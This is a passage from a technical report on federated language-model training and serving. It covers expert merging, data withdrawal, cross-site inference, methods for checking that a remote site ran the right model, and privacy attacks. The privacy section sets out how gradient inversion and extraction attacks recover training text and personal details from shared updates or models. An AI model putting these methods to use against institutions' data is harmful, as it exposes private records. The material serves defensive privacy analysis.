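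4. The host places all the experts side by side and stacks their router vectors. For each token, each layer runs the four experts with the highest scores and mixes their outputs in proportions set by those scores.
5. To withdraw an owner's data, the host deletes that owner's expert and router vector.

Step 4 needs no further training because every expert was trained alongside the same frozen public expert. When the researchers left out this coordinated training, the average test score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, close to the public model's 36.9. During training, each private expert was compared only with the public expert. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number to each private expert's routing score, so that it ranks above the public expert only if its original score is higher by a margin.

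Owners can also pick public documents that resemble their closed data, and the host can tune the router on these proxies. This optional step raised the score to 47.8.

### What owners gain from the merged model

Shi and colleagues simulated all the data owners, using web text as the public data and mathematics, code and educational text as the closed sets. The joint models in the table are mixtures of experts that they trained on pooled data.

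| Model | Average score | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics owner alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code owner alone | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Average of whole weights | 39.6 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Average of the models' predictions | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint model, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
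| Joint model, double the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo beat the best merging method by 10% and the jointly trained model with equal compute by 1.5 points. The jointly trained model that used all the data beat FlexOlmo by 3.7 points, but it used twice the compute. The 3.7-point gap is the better estimate of how much performance owners lose by keeping their data separate. Shi and colleagues also report a 41% average improvement over the public model, but the improvement calculated from their published averages is 30% in this test and 24% in a larger test with eight experts.

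An owner deciding whether to join should compare the merged model with its own expert. Merging barely raised the mathematics owner's score in its own subject, from 50.4 to 50.7, and lowered the code owner's from 22.4 to 17.3. In the eight-expert version, the news owner's score on news writing rose from 77.7 to 80.7, while the creative writing owner's score on poems fell from 67.5 to 62.2. Members mostly gain competence outside their own field, so a software company that wants only a better coding model has little reason to join.

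FlexOlmo's lead over plain weight averaging also depends on the data. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) retested it in *MetaMoE* by fine-tuning models on small datasets. On pet, flower and satellite images, FlexOlmo's mean accuracy was 92.9%, against 74.2% for weight averaging. On three sets of common-sense questions, with an 8-billion-parameter language model, weight averaging scored 80.5% and FlexOlmo 77.5%. The question sets resemble one another, so the separately trained copies of the model probably stayed similar enough to average. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their short fine-tuning runs differ from FlexOlmo's long pretraining, so the result is better evidence of where averaging is good enough than of a weakness in FlexOlmo.

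### Successors in 2026

A FlexOlmo expert holds 4.3 billion parameters, or 59% of the anchor's weights, whatever the size of the owner's dataset. Sandia's first set of internal text was 66 times smaller than the smallest closed set in FlexOlmo. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the full-size experts with adapters of different ranks. This reduced a seven-expert model from 33.27 billion parameters to 10.75 billion and raised its score on general tests from 45.5 to 47.2. The news adapter needed only rank 1, about 1.4 million parameters, while the mathematics adapter needed nearly 3 billion, or 86% of all adapter parameters.

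These tests were mostly multiple-choice and reading questions, with no coding, news-writing or poetry benchmark, so the researchers cut the code expert by 98% without measuring whether it could still write code. They also chose the ranks using one of the six groups of tests that make up the final score. They made the adapters by compressing FlexOlmo's finished experts, so owners who train small adapters from the start may get different results.

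The work is part of Danish Foundation Models, a project to build open Danish language models. The goal, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), is a system that lets users download only the languages and subjects they need. The intended contributors include hospitals and public bodies, but the published tests did not use private data from any Danish institution.

Morrison and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, extended separate training to the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. Freezing the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, failed at these stages. Tool use introduces new special tokens, so a tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when it could change the layers that read and write tokens. Reinforcement learning also required changes to attention. The researchers therefore let each expert adjust the shared layers, averaged the experts'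 versions of those layers, and trained a router on a small sample of data from every domain.

The merged five-expert model averaged 49.1, compared with 47.8 for a single model that repeated only the later stages and 50.5 for one that also repeated the continued pretraining. The gap was much larger in code, where the fully retrained model scored 59.6 to the merged model's 49.9. Swapping in a better code expert had raised the merged model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed most other scores by less than a point.

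MetaMoE improves the proxies instead. Jiang and colleagues choose public examples that are both similar to the private data and varied, and each owner also trains its expert on them. The host then tunes the router and the experts together. In the language test above, MetaMoE reached 81.6%, about the same as joint training at 81.3%.

### A single merge or many rounds

The table compares the approaches for a base model of about 7 billion parameters at two bytes each.

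| | Joint rounds | Whole weights averaged once | Full-size experts | Adapters as experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload per site | 112 GB over eight rounds | 14 GB | 8.7 GB | 3 MB to 6 GB |
| Sites work at the same time | Yes, or to a timetable | No | No | No |
| Quality when data differ | Drift, limited by frequent exchange | Can collapse | 7% below joint training on all data | Good on general tests, specialities untested |
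| Growth per member | None | None | 4.3 billion parameters | 1 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Withdrawal | Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | Average the remaining copies again | Delete the expert, redo any tuning | Delete the adapter, redo any tuning |
| Common anchor | Improves every round | Fixed until the merge | Fixed for as long as the experts are in use | Fixed for as long as the adapters are in use |

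The quality row uses results from separate experiments, because neither Shi and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues ran repeated federated rounds on the same split data. A single merge has a clearer advantage in scheduling. The run across four supercomputers needed simultaneous reservations at every site, whereas a FlexOlmo owner could train at any time. The owner would still need substantial compute. Scaling down the anchor's training compute gives an estimate of at least 1,800 GPU-hours for 50 billion tokens, or about ten days on a server with eight H100s.

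Adding members makes the combined model more expensive to serve. FlexOlmo with eight experts has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token, nearly three times as many as the anchor has. Running fewer experts saves computation but can reduce quality. Morrison and colleagues' model scored 48.2 with four of its five experts active and 36.8 with three.

The anchor ties the members together for longer than a training round does. If the organisers replace the anchor with a better model, every owner has to retrain its expert, which an owner cannot do if it has deleted its training data or its permission to use the data has expired. Morrison and colleagues list the need to retrain among their method's limitations.

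### Withdrawing a contribution

Shi and colleagues claim that deleting an expert completely removes its data from the model. This is true of a FlexOlmo model without router tuning, because no other weight depended on that data. When they left out the news expert, news writing got worse and other tasks barely changed. Deletion would not work in a normally trained mixture of experts, because joint training spreads each document's influence over many experts. *EMO* (2026) shows that such models also perform much worse when a host keeps only some of the experts.

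Router tuning weakens the guarantee because the host adjusts all the router vectors together, with every expert present, on proxy documents that each owner chose to resemble its private data. If one owner leaves, the other vectors keep a trace of its expert and of its choice of documents. The trace is probably small, because the router has about a million parameters and one expert has 4.3 billion. Storing the untuned vectors and repeating the tuning without the departing owner would remove it. A federation that expects members to leave could also skip tuning, which added only about one point.

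The newer methods leave more of a withdrawn expert in the merged model. In the model that Morrison and colleagues built, the expert's changes to attention remain in the averaged shared layers, at a quarter of their original strength with four contributors. *MixtureKit* (2025) similarly criticizes Branch-Train-MiX, an older method that also averages the shared layers, because its merged model does not keep each expert separate and intact. MetaMoE's last step changes the remaining experts themselves. In these cases, the host can remove an expert exactly only if it has kept every original part and repeats the merge.

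Copies of an expert that have already left the host cannot be recalled. Ai2 published FlexOlmo openly, so anyone who downloaded an expert can keep using it. Deleting an expert also does not undo the anchor's training on any of the same text that appeared in its public data. An owner that wants a right to withdraw needs a contract covering where copies may go, and should probably let members query a hosted model instead of downloading the experts.

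People who hold a shared expert's weights can recover some of the data its owner trained it on. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how often they reproduced the continuation almost exactly. The mathematics expert alone did so for 1.6% of the documents, the merged model for 0.7%, and the public model, which had never trained on them, for 0.1%. The 1.6% figure matters more for a shared expert because anyone with the file can run it alone. Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training for sensitive data, which each owner can choose separately, but they did not measure how much this would reduce quality.

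The router vector also reveals a little about the owner's documents, since it starts as an average of them. Mixing in public proxies protects this average only weakly. Jiang and colleagues say it makes the private average unrecoverable, because outsiders do not know how many private examples went into it. But with 500 proxies and 50,000 private examples, the private average makes up 99% of the vector, so an outsider can approximate it without knowing the exact number. However, an average over thousands of documents mostly reveals their subject, which the members of a federation usually know already.

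### Models with a trillion parameters

Kotevska and colleagues expect trillion-parameter federations to exchange low-rank adapters or sparse changes instead of full weights. If an adapter held 0.3% of the model's weights, as the rank-16 adapters in FlexMoRE do, it would be about 6 GB, compared with 2 TB for the model. Adapters suit a federation whose many members each want to add a little specialist knowledge to a finished model. Each member would still need to hold the whole model in memory to train its adapter, and the weights alone require at least 25 H100s.

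At FlexOlmo's proportions, each full-size expert added to a trillion-parameter model would have about 590 billion parameters, and ten would bring the total to nearly 7 trillion. Full-size experts therefore make sense only for a handful of owners with very large and distinct data collections and a host that can serve the combined model. Trillion-parameter models are often already mixtures of many small experts, so an owner might add a few small experts instead, but FlexOlmo and the successors described above all started from ordinary, non-mixture models with at most 8 billion parameters.

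Neither method trains the anchor, so a group that wants to pretrain a new trillion-parameter model still needs joint training rounds with heavy compression. At the 146-fold compression used in the Covenant-72B run, each update would shrink to about 27 GB, which a 10-gigabit link could send in 22 seconds. Averaging whole weights once is still an option after light fine-tuning on similar data. It requires a single 2-terabyte upload, which takes about half an hour on the same link.

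## Running models across several sites

A federation can run a trained model in three ways. It can route each request to a single site, split a request so that one site processes the prompt and another generates the answer, or split the model so that each site computes some of its layers. The choice determines how much data crosses the link between sites, how often it crosses, and how many institutions handle each user's prompt.

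### How operators measure serving

*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes the two phases in which a language model answers a prompt. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it generates one token at a time. In both phases, every layer stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which the model uses to process later tokens. Because of this stored data, called the KV cache, the model doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each new token.

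Operators use four main measures:

- Time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the start of the answer.
- Time per token is the average gap between the tokens that follow.
- Throughput, as in training, is a rate for the whole system, here in tokens or requests completed per second.
- Cold start is the time needed to obtain a machine and load the weights when the model is not already running.

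With a time to first token of 2 seconds and a time per token of 50 milliseconds, a 200-token answer takes about 12 seconds.

Batching, or processing several requests together, improves throughput but worsens the other measures. At each decode step, the chips read all the weights from memory, whether the step extends one answer or fifty. A larger batch spreads this work over more requests, but each step takes longer and new requests may have to wait for a place in the batch.

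The gain is smaller when prompts are long, because prefill already keeps the chips busy. The uncompressed baseline in *AnchorKV* (2026) took 5.3 seconds to answer one request with a 32,000-token prompt, at 12.2 tokens per second. Three such requests together took 13.7 seconds, 2.6 times as long, and throughput rose 15% to 14.0 tokens per second.

### Sending each request to one site

Argonne's Federated Inference Resource Scheduling Toolkit (FIRST) offers open models on supercomputers through one web address (Tanikanti, Côté et al., 2025). A researcher logs in through her own institution and receives an access token that lasts 48 hours. Her programs send requests in OpenAI's API format, so she can reuse existing code. A gateway outside the supercomputers checks her permissions and turns each request into a Globus Compute task. An endpoint at the cluster passes the request to vLLM, an open-source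 program for serving models.

If the model is already loaded, or "hot", vLLM starts processing the request immediately. Otherwise the request waits in the batch queue and then for the weights to load. Reading 800 GB of weights for a 405-billion-parameter model at 5 GB per second would add almost three minutes. FIRST therefore keeps idle nodes for two hours before releasing them, which can waste up to 16 GPU-hours on an eight-GPU node. Users can check which models are running, starting or queued.

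Tanikanti and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on nodes with eight A100 GPUs. At one request per second, the median time to a complete answer was 9.2 seconds through FIRST and 3.0 seconds with direct requests to vLLM. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests sent at once.

| Setup | Median time to a complete answer | Requests per second | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM alone | 80.2 s | 5.8 | 1,054 |
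| FIRST, one copy of the model | 46.9 s | 9.2 | 1,677 |
| FIRST, one copy, in the scaling test | 54.5 s | 8.3 | 1,432 |
| FIRST, four copies | 16.0 s | 23.9 | 4,131 |

FIRST did better under heavy load because its gateway queues requests, whereas vLLM's own web server had historically handled them in a single thread. A better web server in vLLM could remove this advantage. The two single-copy results differ by 17% in tokens per second, so small differences in these tests mean little. Four copies produced only 2.9 times as many tokens as one, which the researchers attribute to how Globus Compute distributes requests.

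Real demand was much lower. In ten months the service handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users and produced just over 10 billion tokens, an average of about 380 per second. That is less than a quarter of what one busy node produced in the test. The daily average was about 33 million tokens, although the abstract refers to "billions of tokens daily".

The federated part of FIRST is a proof of concept across two Argonne clusters, Sophia and Polaris. For each request, the software first looks for a cluster where the model is running or queued, then for one with free nodes, and otherwise takes the first cluster on its list. A request could therefore wait for a queued model to start on one cluster while the other has free nodes. Both clusters belong to the same facility, so the test did not involve separate owners.

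*AI4EOSC* (Heredia, López García and colleagues, 2025) describes a European research platform that comes closer to federated inference. The platform draws on clouds in Spain, Slovakia, Portugal, Turkey and Poland. Each provider runs its own language models with vLLM behind a local gateway, and a central gateway combines the local ones into a single service. Each provider can therefore choose its models and withdraw its machines without the others having to change theirs.

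Most comparable services have one owner. Chat AI, a German service, connects a public web server to models that run as ordinary supercomputer jobs. The web server's remote login can run only one fixed script, which limits what an intruder there could do (*Chat AI*, 2024). The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre has instead set aside about a dozen of the more than 2,500 nodes of its Alps system for permanent services. In *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026), Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues consider resubmitting batch jobs a fragile way to imitate a permanent service, but they warn that dedicated nodes may sit idle when traffic is low.

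A central gateway can also become a bottleneck. *ExaServe* (2026) reports tests on up to 256 nodes of Aurora, with 3,072 copies of a model. Request throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes, but no central proxy in the tests could stream tokens to users within the interactive latency target. A federation that expects many simultaneous chat users may need to let them connect directly to the chosen site.

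Distance adds relatively little to response time when one site handles the whole request. *SkyWalker* (2025) puts the delay between cloud regions at up to 200 milliseconds, while a language model often takes seconds or tens of seconds to respond. Sending a request to a more distant site is often worthwhile if that site already holds part of the prompt in its KV cache. On eight H200 GPUs, a trillion-parameter model took 1.84 seconds to process 32,000 tokens and 0.72 seconds to process 8,000. Sending the 32,000-token prompt to a site 45 milliseconds away that already holds the first 24,000 tokens would therefore save about a second. *GORGO* (2026) describes a router that weighs stored prompts, each site's load and network delay, and adjusts the weights using the measured time to first token.

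### Reading the prompt at one site and writing the answer at another

Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so operators often run them on separate groups of chips. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls this the industry standard. The chips that read the prompt must send the KV cache to those that write the answer. The network inside a data centre is fast enough for this, but between sites the transfer can take longer than the prefill.

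The size of the KV cache depends on the model. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, each token takes:

2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

A 100,000-token prompt therefore produces about 33 GB, which takes 2.6 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second and 26 seconds at 10.

The user does not always notice this delay. The Mooncake system sends each layer's keys and values as soon as it has computed them, so the transfer adds almost no delay if it finishes within the prefill. A vLLM connector described in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* fetches the cache only after prefill, which adds the whole transfer to the time to first token. The compression method in *AnchorKV* shrinks the transfer about 20-fold, which would reduce the 33 GB to 1.6 GB, but makes prefill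 take 12% to 30% longer.

Newer models produce less state. Some replace most of their attention layers with layers whose stored state does not grow with the prompt. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, examines an internal trillion-parameter model of this kind. The paper's published cache sizes imply about 1.9 GB for 100,000 tokens, one-seventeenth as much as the 70-billion-parameter model above.

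The researchers designed a system in which 32 H200 GPUs read long prompts and send the resulting cache over a 100-gigabit link to a cluster of 64 slower H20 GPUs. The H20 cluster writes all the answers and reads any prompt with fewer than 19,400 new tokens. About half the requests cross the link, using an average of 13 gigabits per second in total. With the 70-billion-parameter model's cache, the same requests would need about 186 gigabits per second, nearly twice the link's capacity.

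*Prefill-as-a-Service* reports 54% more throughput than a cluster of 96 H20 GPUs, and a 64% lower time to first token at the 90th percentile (3.5 seconds instead of 9.7). The paper calculates these figures from measured speeds, so they are not results from live traffic. Its system also includes faster chips (H200s), and the throughput gain falls to about 15% at equal cost. Sending every prompt to the H200s raised throughput by only 16% over the H20 cluster, so much of the 54% gain came from choosing which requests to send.

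Long conversations are harder to serve because each new message builds on all the earlier ones. If the system picks a new decode site for each turn, the full KV cache has to cross the network again. Keeping a conversation at one site avoids most of this traffic. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* describes how to reduce it further by having the decode chips also process short follow-up messages.

### Splitting the layers between sites

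If a model is too large for any one site, several sites can each hold some of its layers. The first site runs its layers and sends the result to the next. The last site chooses the token and sends it back to the first, which needs that token to start on the next one. Each token therefore takes at least one network round trip. With a round trip of 45 milliseconds, the sites cannot generate a single answer faster than about 22 tokens per second (1 ÷ 0.045). If computation across the sites adds 20 milliseconds per token, the speed falls to about 15 tokens per second.

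More bandwidth does not help, because each token requires sending only about 16 KB between sites if the layers pass on 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each. More chips can shorten the computation but not the round trip. Speculative decoding can raise the limit by having a small model guess several tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. If the large model accepts four tokens per round trip on average, the limit rises to about 89 tokens per second.

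Keeping several batches in progress at once recovers throughput but doesn't speed up individual answers. In the example, each site computes for 10 milliseconds out of every 65. With six batches moving around the loop, each site is busy 92% of the time, but every answer still advances at 15 tokens per second. The sites also need memory for six times as many KV caches. *DeServe* (2025) applies this idea to jobs where no user is waiting for an answer. In its experiments across two US cloud regions 58 milliseconds apart, performance dropped quickly as delay increased unless the system used smaller batches and moved KV caches out of GPU memory.

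Splitting each layer between sites is impractical. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) describes the usual method, which needs two exchanges per layer. An 80-layer model would need 160 exchanges per token, which would take 3.6 seconds at 22.5 milliseconds each way.

Systems that split a model across scattered machines therefore try to use as few stages as possible, and *Parallax* (2025) builds this rule into its scheduler. Splitting a model this way can still be faster than running it on one small machine. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which distant servers, each with a few gigabytes of GPU memory, together ran a model much faster than a single machine that kept fetching weights from ordinary memory or disk.

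| | Route whole requests | Split prompt and answer | Split the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent for a 100,000-token prompt | Under 1 MB of text | 33 GB | 1.6 GB per crossing |
| Data sent while writing | The answer's text | The answer's text | 16 KB per token per crossing |
| Effect of a 45 ms round trip | Once per request | Once per request, plus the transfer | On every token |
| Model sites that handle the prompt | One | Two | All of them |

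The data amounts are for the 70-billion-parameter model. If each institution can hold a full copy of the model, routing is the simplest option and exposes prompts to the fewest sites.

### Who can read a prompt

Whoever runs a model normally has access to the prompts, and the services that carry them may too. FIRST's gateway logs all user activity, and its web interface stores users' sessions. The model runs at Argonne, but each request and answer passes through the Globus Compute service, which runs on Amazon's cloud, although Tanikanti and colleagues present FIRST as a way to avoid commercial clouds. A laboratory with sensitive prompts should ask whether Globus or Amazon could read them in transit and how long any copies last.

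Retrieval can send another site data that the user didn't type. One assistant built on FIRST finds relevant passages in technical manuals and adds them to the prompt. If a hospital did this with patient records and sent the prompt to a partner's model, the partner would receive those passages even if it had no right to open the record system. The hospital should therefore apply its sharing rules to the finished prompt as well as to the database.

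*HACO* (2026) describes commercial services that route requests across regions without telling the developer where processing took place. Amazon Bedrock lets customers choose between routing within one geographic area and routing worldwide. A federation bound by data-protection law needs at least to keep routing within one area, and should record which site handled each request.

Splitting a request or a model across sites does not hide the prompt from them. A site that receives the KV cache and holds the model can ask the model to repeat the text so far. If the model is split by layer, the site with the first layers receives the prompt itself, and later sites may be able to reconstruct much of it from the intermediate results they receive. Trusted execution environments, which isolate code and data from the machine's operator, could reduce this exposure.

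Sharing a KV cache between institutions creates another leak. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse the stored state and answer the second one sooner. An outsider could submit a guessed document and time the first token. For the trillion-parameter model above, reading 32,000 tokens takes 1.84 seconds, so a much faster reply would suggest that someone had already submitted that text. The attacker must guess the beginning of the document exactly, which is unlikely for private notes but feasible for a leaked draft or a standard form with few possible entries.

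The simplest defence is to give each institution its own cache and share only public text, such as common instructions. Each institution then has to process any other document once itself, even if another institution has already done so. The routing method also affects privacy. *SkyWalker* offers one method that picks a site from the user and session identifiers, and another that keeps an index of prompt beginnings across regions. The index finds more matches, but it also gives the router a record of what users have asked.

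### Checking that a site ran the right model

A remote site can save money by running a smaller or less precise model than it promised, or it can make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which some providers of Kimi K2 matched only 61% to 72% of a reference version's tool-calling behaviour. It also describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks.

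Rerunning the prompt and comparing the answers does not work well, because rounding depends on the chip, the software and the other requests in the batch, and one small difference can change every later word. In one test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, although the model always picked its most likely token.

Cryptographic proofs would give the strongest guarantee but are far too slow. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that one such system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and 18 more days to check the proof. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a lighter scheme, in which the provider commits to its intermediate results and an auditor checks a few short proofs.

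The practical methods recompute part of the work. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer because the chips can process all the tokens together. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times, so checking a random 1% of the traffic would add about 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing time.

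TOPLOC compares activations, the numbers passed between layers. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer, compressed to 258 bytes. At that rate, FIRST's 10 billion tokens would need about 80 GB of records. The checker recomputes these values and accepts small differences. In tests, Ong and colleagues caught every substituted model, altered prompt and reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, with no false alarms. But they found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect such minor changes.

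Matching activations also do not prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model and then run the correct model over it once to produce the activation records. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) says such methods prove that someone can reconstruct the computation, not that the text is authentic.

The token-based method in DiFR closes this gap by using the random numbers behind each token choice. The provider and the checker start from the same random seed, so they should choose the same token more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the checker measures how far the provider's choice scores below its own. The method adds no traffic between the sites. The table gives approximate results for Karvonen and colleagues' two methods at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

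| Change at the provider | Tokens needed, comparing tokens | Tokens needed, comparing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 100 to 500 | 1 to 4 |
| KV cache cut to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4, or up to 20 on a noisier model |

Detecting changes may be harder in a federation because its sites use different chips. When honest results from several kinds of GPU were pooled, the token method still caught large changes but could not reliably detect a small change in how randomly one model chose its words. Comparing activations across different GPUs also took more data. To detect the 8-bit KV cache almost perfectly on that model, DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32, compared with less than one byte each when the GPUs matched. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the checks would also flag about one honest batch in a hundred, so a federation should repeat a failed check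 before accusing a partner.

Both methods require the checker to have the weights, so a member cannot check a partner that keeps its model secret. The checker also needs the prompt, so one more party can read it. The institution that sent the request can avoid this by doing the check itself, if it has enough GPUs to hold the model. It can also send test prompts that contain nothing sensitive, if they look like ordinary traffic. Tests that always ask for the most likely token need no shared seed, but a dishonest site could recognise them and use the correct model only for those requests.

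## What shared updates reveal about private data

A federated run keeps each site's records at home, but everything the site sends out depends on them. Someone who sees an update can try to reconstruct the training text from the change in the weights, and someone who can query the shared model can try to make it reproduce its training data. Keeping raw data in place therefore doesn't guarantee that others can't learn what is in it.

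Researchers distinguish four kinds of attack:

- Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from a gradient or an update.
- Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it better than similar records it has never seen.
- Property inference works out a fact about a whole dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a rare disease.
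- Extraction makes the trained model write out pieces of its training text.

The aggregator is in the best position to attack because it receives every site's update. Most studies assume that it is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. A malicious aggregator could also alter the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more private data, though a site that inspects the model might notice. A participating site sees the shared model after each round. With only two sites, each can subtract its own contribution from the average to recover the other's update exactly. An outsider may see only the finished model's answers.

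### Reconstructing text from a gradient

*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the basic gradient inversion attack. An attacker who has the model and one site's gradient starts with random inputs, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the inputs until the two gradients match.

Newer attacks on language models take a shortcut by comparing gradients with the model's own token vectors. Suppose a layer multiplies a token's vector z = (2, −1, 3) by a weight matrix, and the error signal that comes back is e = (0.5, −2). The gradient for the matrix is every number in z times every number in e, so its two columns, (1, −0.5, 1.5) and (−4, 2, −6), are both multiples of z. The attacker can search the model's token vectors for one that lies along the same line.

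When a batch has several tokens, each column is a mixture of all their vectors, and the attacker tests which tokens in the vocabulary have vectors in the space the columns span. This works while the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions, which is 2,560 for Google's Gemma 3 4B. Beyond that, the columns can span the whole space, so every token passes the test.

In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma 3 4B in this way as an honest-but-curious aggregator. They also tested the attack with random noise added to the gradient. An earlier attack, DAGER, recovered nothing once the noise reached 0.00001 per number, because it accepts or rejects each token by a strict threshold. TIGER instead adjusts a vector until it lies as close to the space as possible, and it recovered 97% of a single short text at the same noise level. A site that had tested its defence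 only against DAGER would have wrongly concluded that its data was safe.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) attacks larger batches by picking out plausible tokens, assembling them into candidate sentences, and choosing the set whose gradients best add up to the observed one. For 16 film reviews and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it scored 76 on a measure that takes word order into account, compared with 32 for DAGER. Li and Li report that it still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128. With GPT-2, a much smaller model, reconstructing 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

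The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the overlap between recovered and true text regardless of word order. A perfect match scores 100, while a score near 20 may reflect little more than common words. The attacker was the aggregator in every case.

| Study | Model | Site's data | Local training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 1 text of 16 tokens | One step | 98.8 |
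| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 8 texts of 16 tokens | One step | 92.2 |
| Kalikman and colleagues, noise of 0.001 | Gemma 3 4B | 8 texts of 16 tokens | One step | 19.4 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J 6B | 8 reviews of up to 512 tokens | One step | 88.4 |
| Li and Li | GPT-2 | Reviews in mini-batches of 4 | 2 passes | 99.1 |
| Li and Li | GPT-2 | Reviews in mini-batches of 4 | 20 passes | 95.7 |

Kalikman and colleagues report scores above 70 at every noise level they tried, but only for a single text. They tested noise only up to 0.001, although the model still learned about as well at 0.01. Ten times more noise might therefore have defeated the attack with little effect on learning.

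Images can be easier to recover than text. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that a passive attacker recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a single one-step round. Sending only a low-rank adapter does not by itself prevent image recovery, since *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reconstructs images from one-step adapter updates with batches of 4 and 16.

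### Many local steps

These one-step attacks are some distance from real federations, whose sites usually train for tens or hundreds of steps before sending anything. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) notes that most inversion attacks need small batches and complete access to the model's parameters. After H plain gradient steps, the aggregator sees only the total:

w_old − w_m = η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_H)

A site that trains for several steps before sharing an update sends the total change to its weights, which mixes information from far more text than one gradient does. The site also computes every gradient after the first at weights the aggregator never sees, so an attacker cannot reproduce those gradients exactly.

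The GPT-2 results show how weak this protection can be. When Li and Li lowered the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the score rose from 94.5 to 99.8. A site that takes tiny steps barely changes its model, so its update is almost the same as one gradient over all its data. Li and Li do not report how many reviews the site held. A site with 16 reviews, just enough to fill their largest mini-batch, would take 40 steps in ten passes. The test therefore shows that repeated passes over a small dataset are unsafe, but it gives much weaker evidence about 500 steps on fresh text.

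The size of an update does not make it impossible to recover text from a long round. Suppose a site takes 500 steps on batches of 64 texts with 2,048 tokens each. That is 66 million tokens, or about 260 MB of text. The update for a 7-billion-parameter model is 14 GB, over 50 times as large, so it is large enough to encode the text even if no current attack can recover it. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that attackers can also combine several rounds.

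Longer training also gives the aggregator another way to learn about a site's data. Adding the site's update to the old weights produces a model tuned on that site's data alone, which the aggregator can then prompt. Repeated passes over the same records make them easier to extract, so the roughly 160 passes that Frontier may have made in the chemistry run would have been a poor choice for confidential data.

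### Extracting records from the shared model

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, tested what one member of a federation can learn about another without breaking any rules. They simulated five institutions that fine-tuned adapters for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on Chinese legal documents, over ten rounds of federated averaging. One institution, acting as the attacker, prompted the shared model with the 50 tokens before each name, address or birthday in its own records and generated 15 continuations per prompt. Legal documents use set phrases, so the words before a birthday in one institution's files often come before birthdays in another's.

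The attacks recovered up to 56.6% of the personal details that appeared only in the victim's records. The percentage excludes details that began with the same characters as another, because the researchers could not have told which one the model had produced. The documents were public, and the base models may have seen some of them before. A real attacker could not easily tell a true birthday from an invented one or know which institution it came from.

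Even so, every member of an ordinary federation receives everything the attack needs. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) also extracted training data from a shared model using simple text generation, and found that leakage grew with model size.

There is less evidence on membership and property inference, which neither the inversion studies nor Hu and colleagues measured. Both attacks could do harm without revealing any text, for example by confirming that a known person's file was in a psychiatric hospital's training data.

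### Differential privacy

Each of these attacks sets a lower limit on what leaks, and the next one may do better. Differential privacy sets an upper limit. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are the same except that one protected unit, such as a patient's record, is missing from D′. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

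The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means the results would look nearly the same with or without the unit, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases outside the ε limit. Ignoring δ, an observer who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data can become at most 73% sure from the results when ε = 1, and at most 88% sure when ε = 2.

The usual training method adds four steps to ordinary gradient descent:

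1. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
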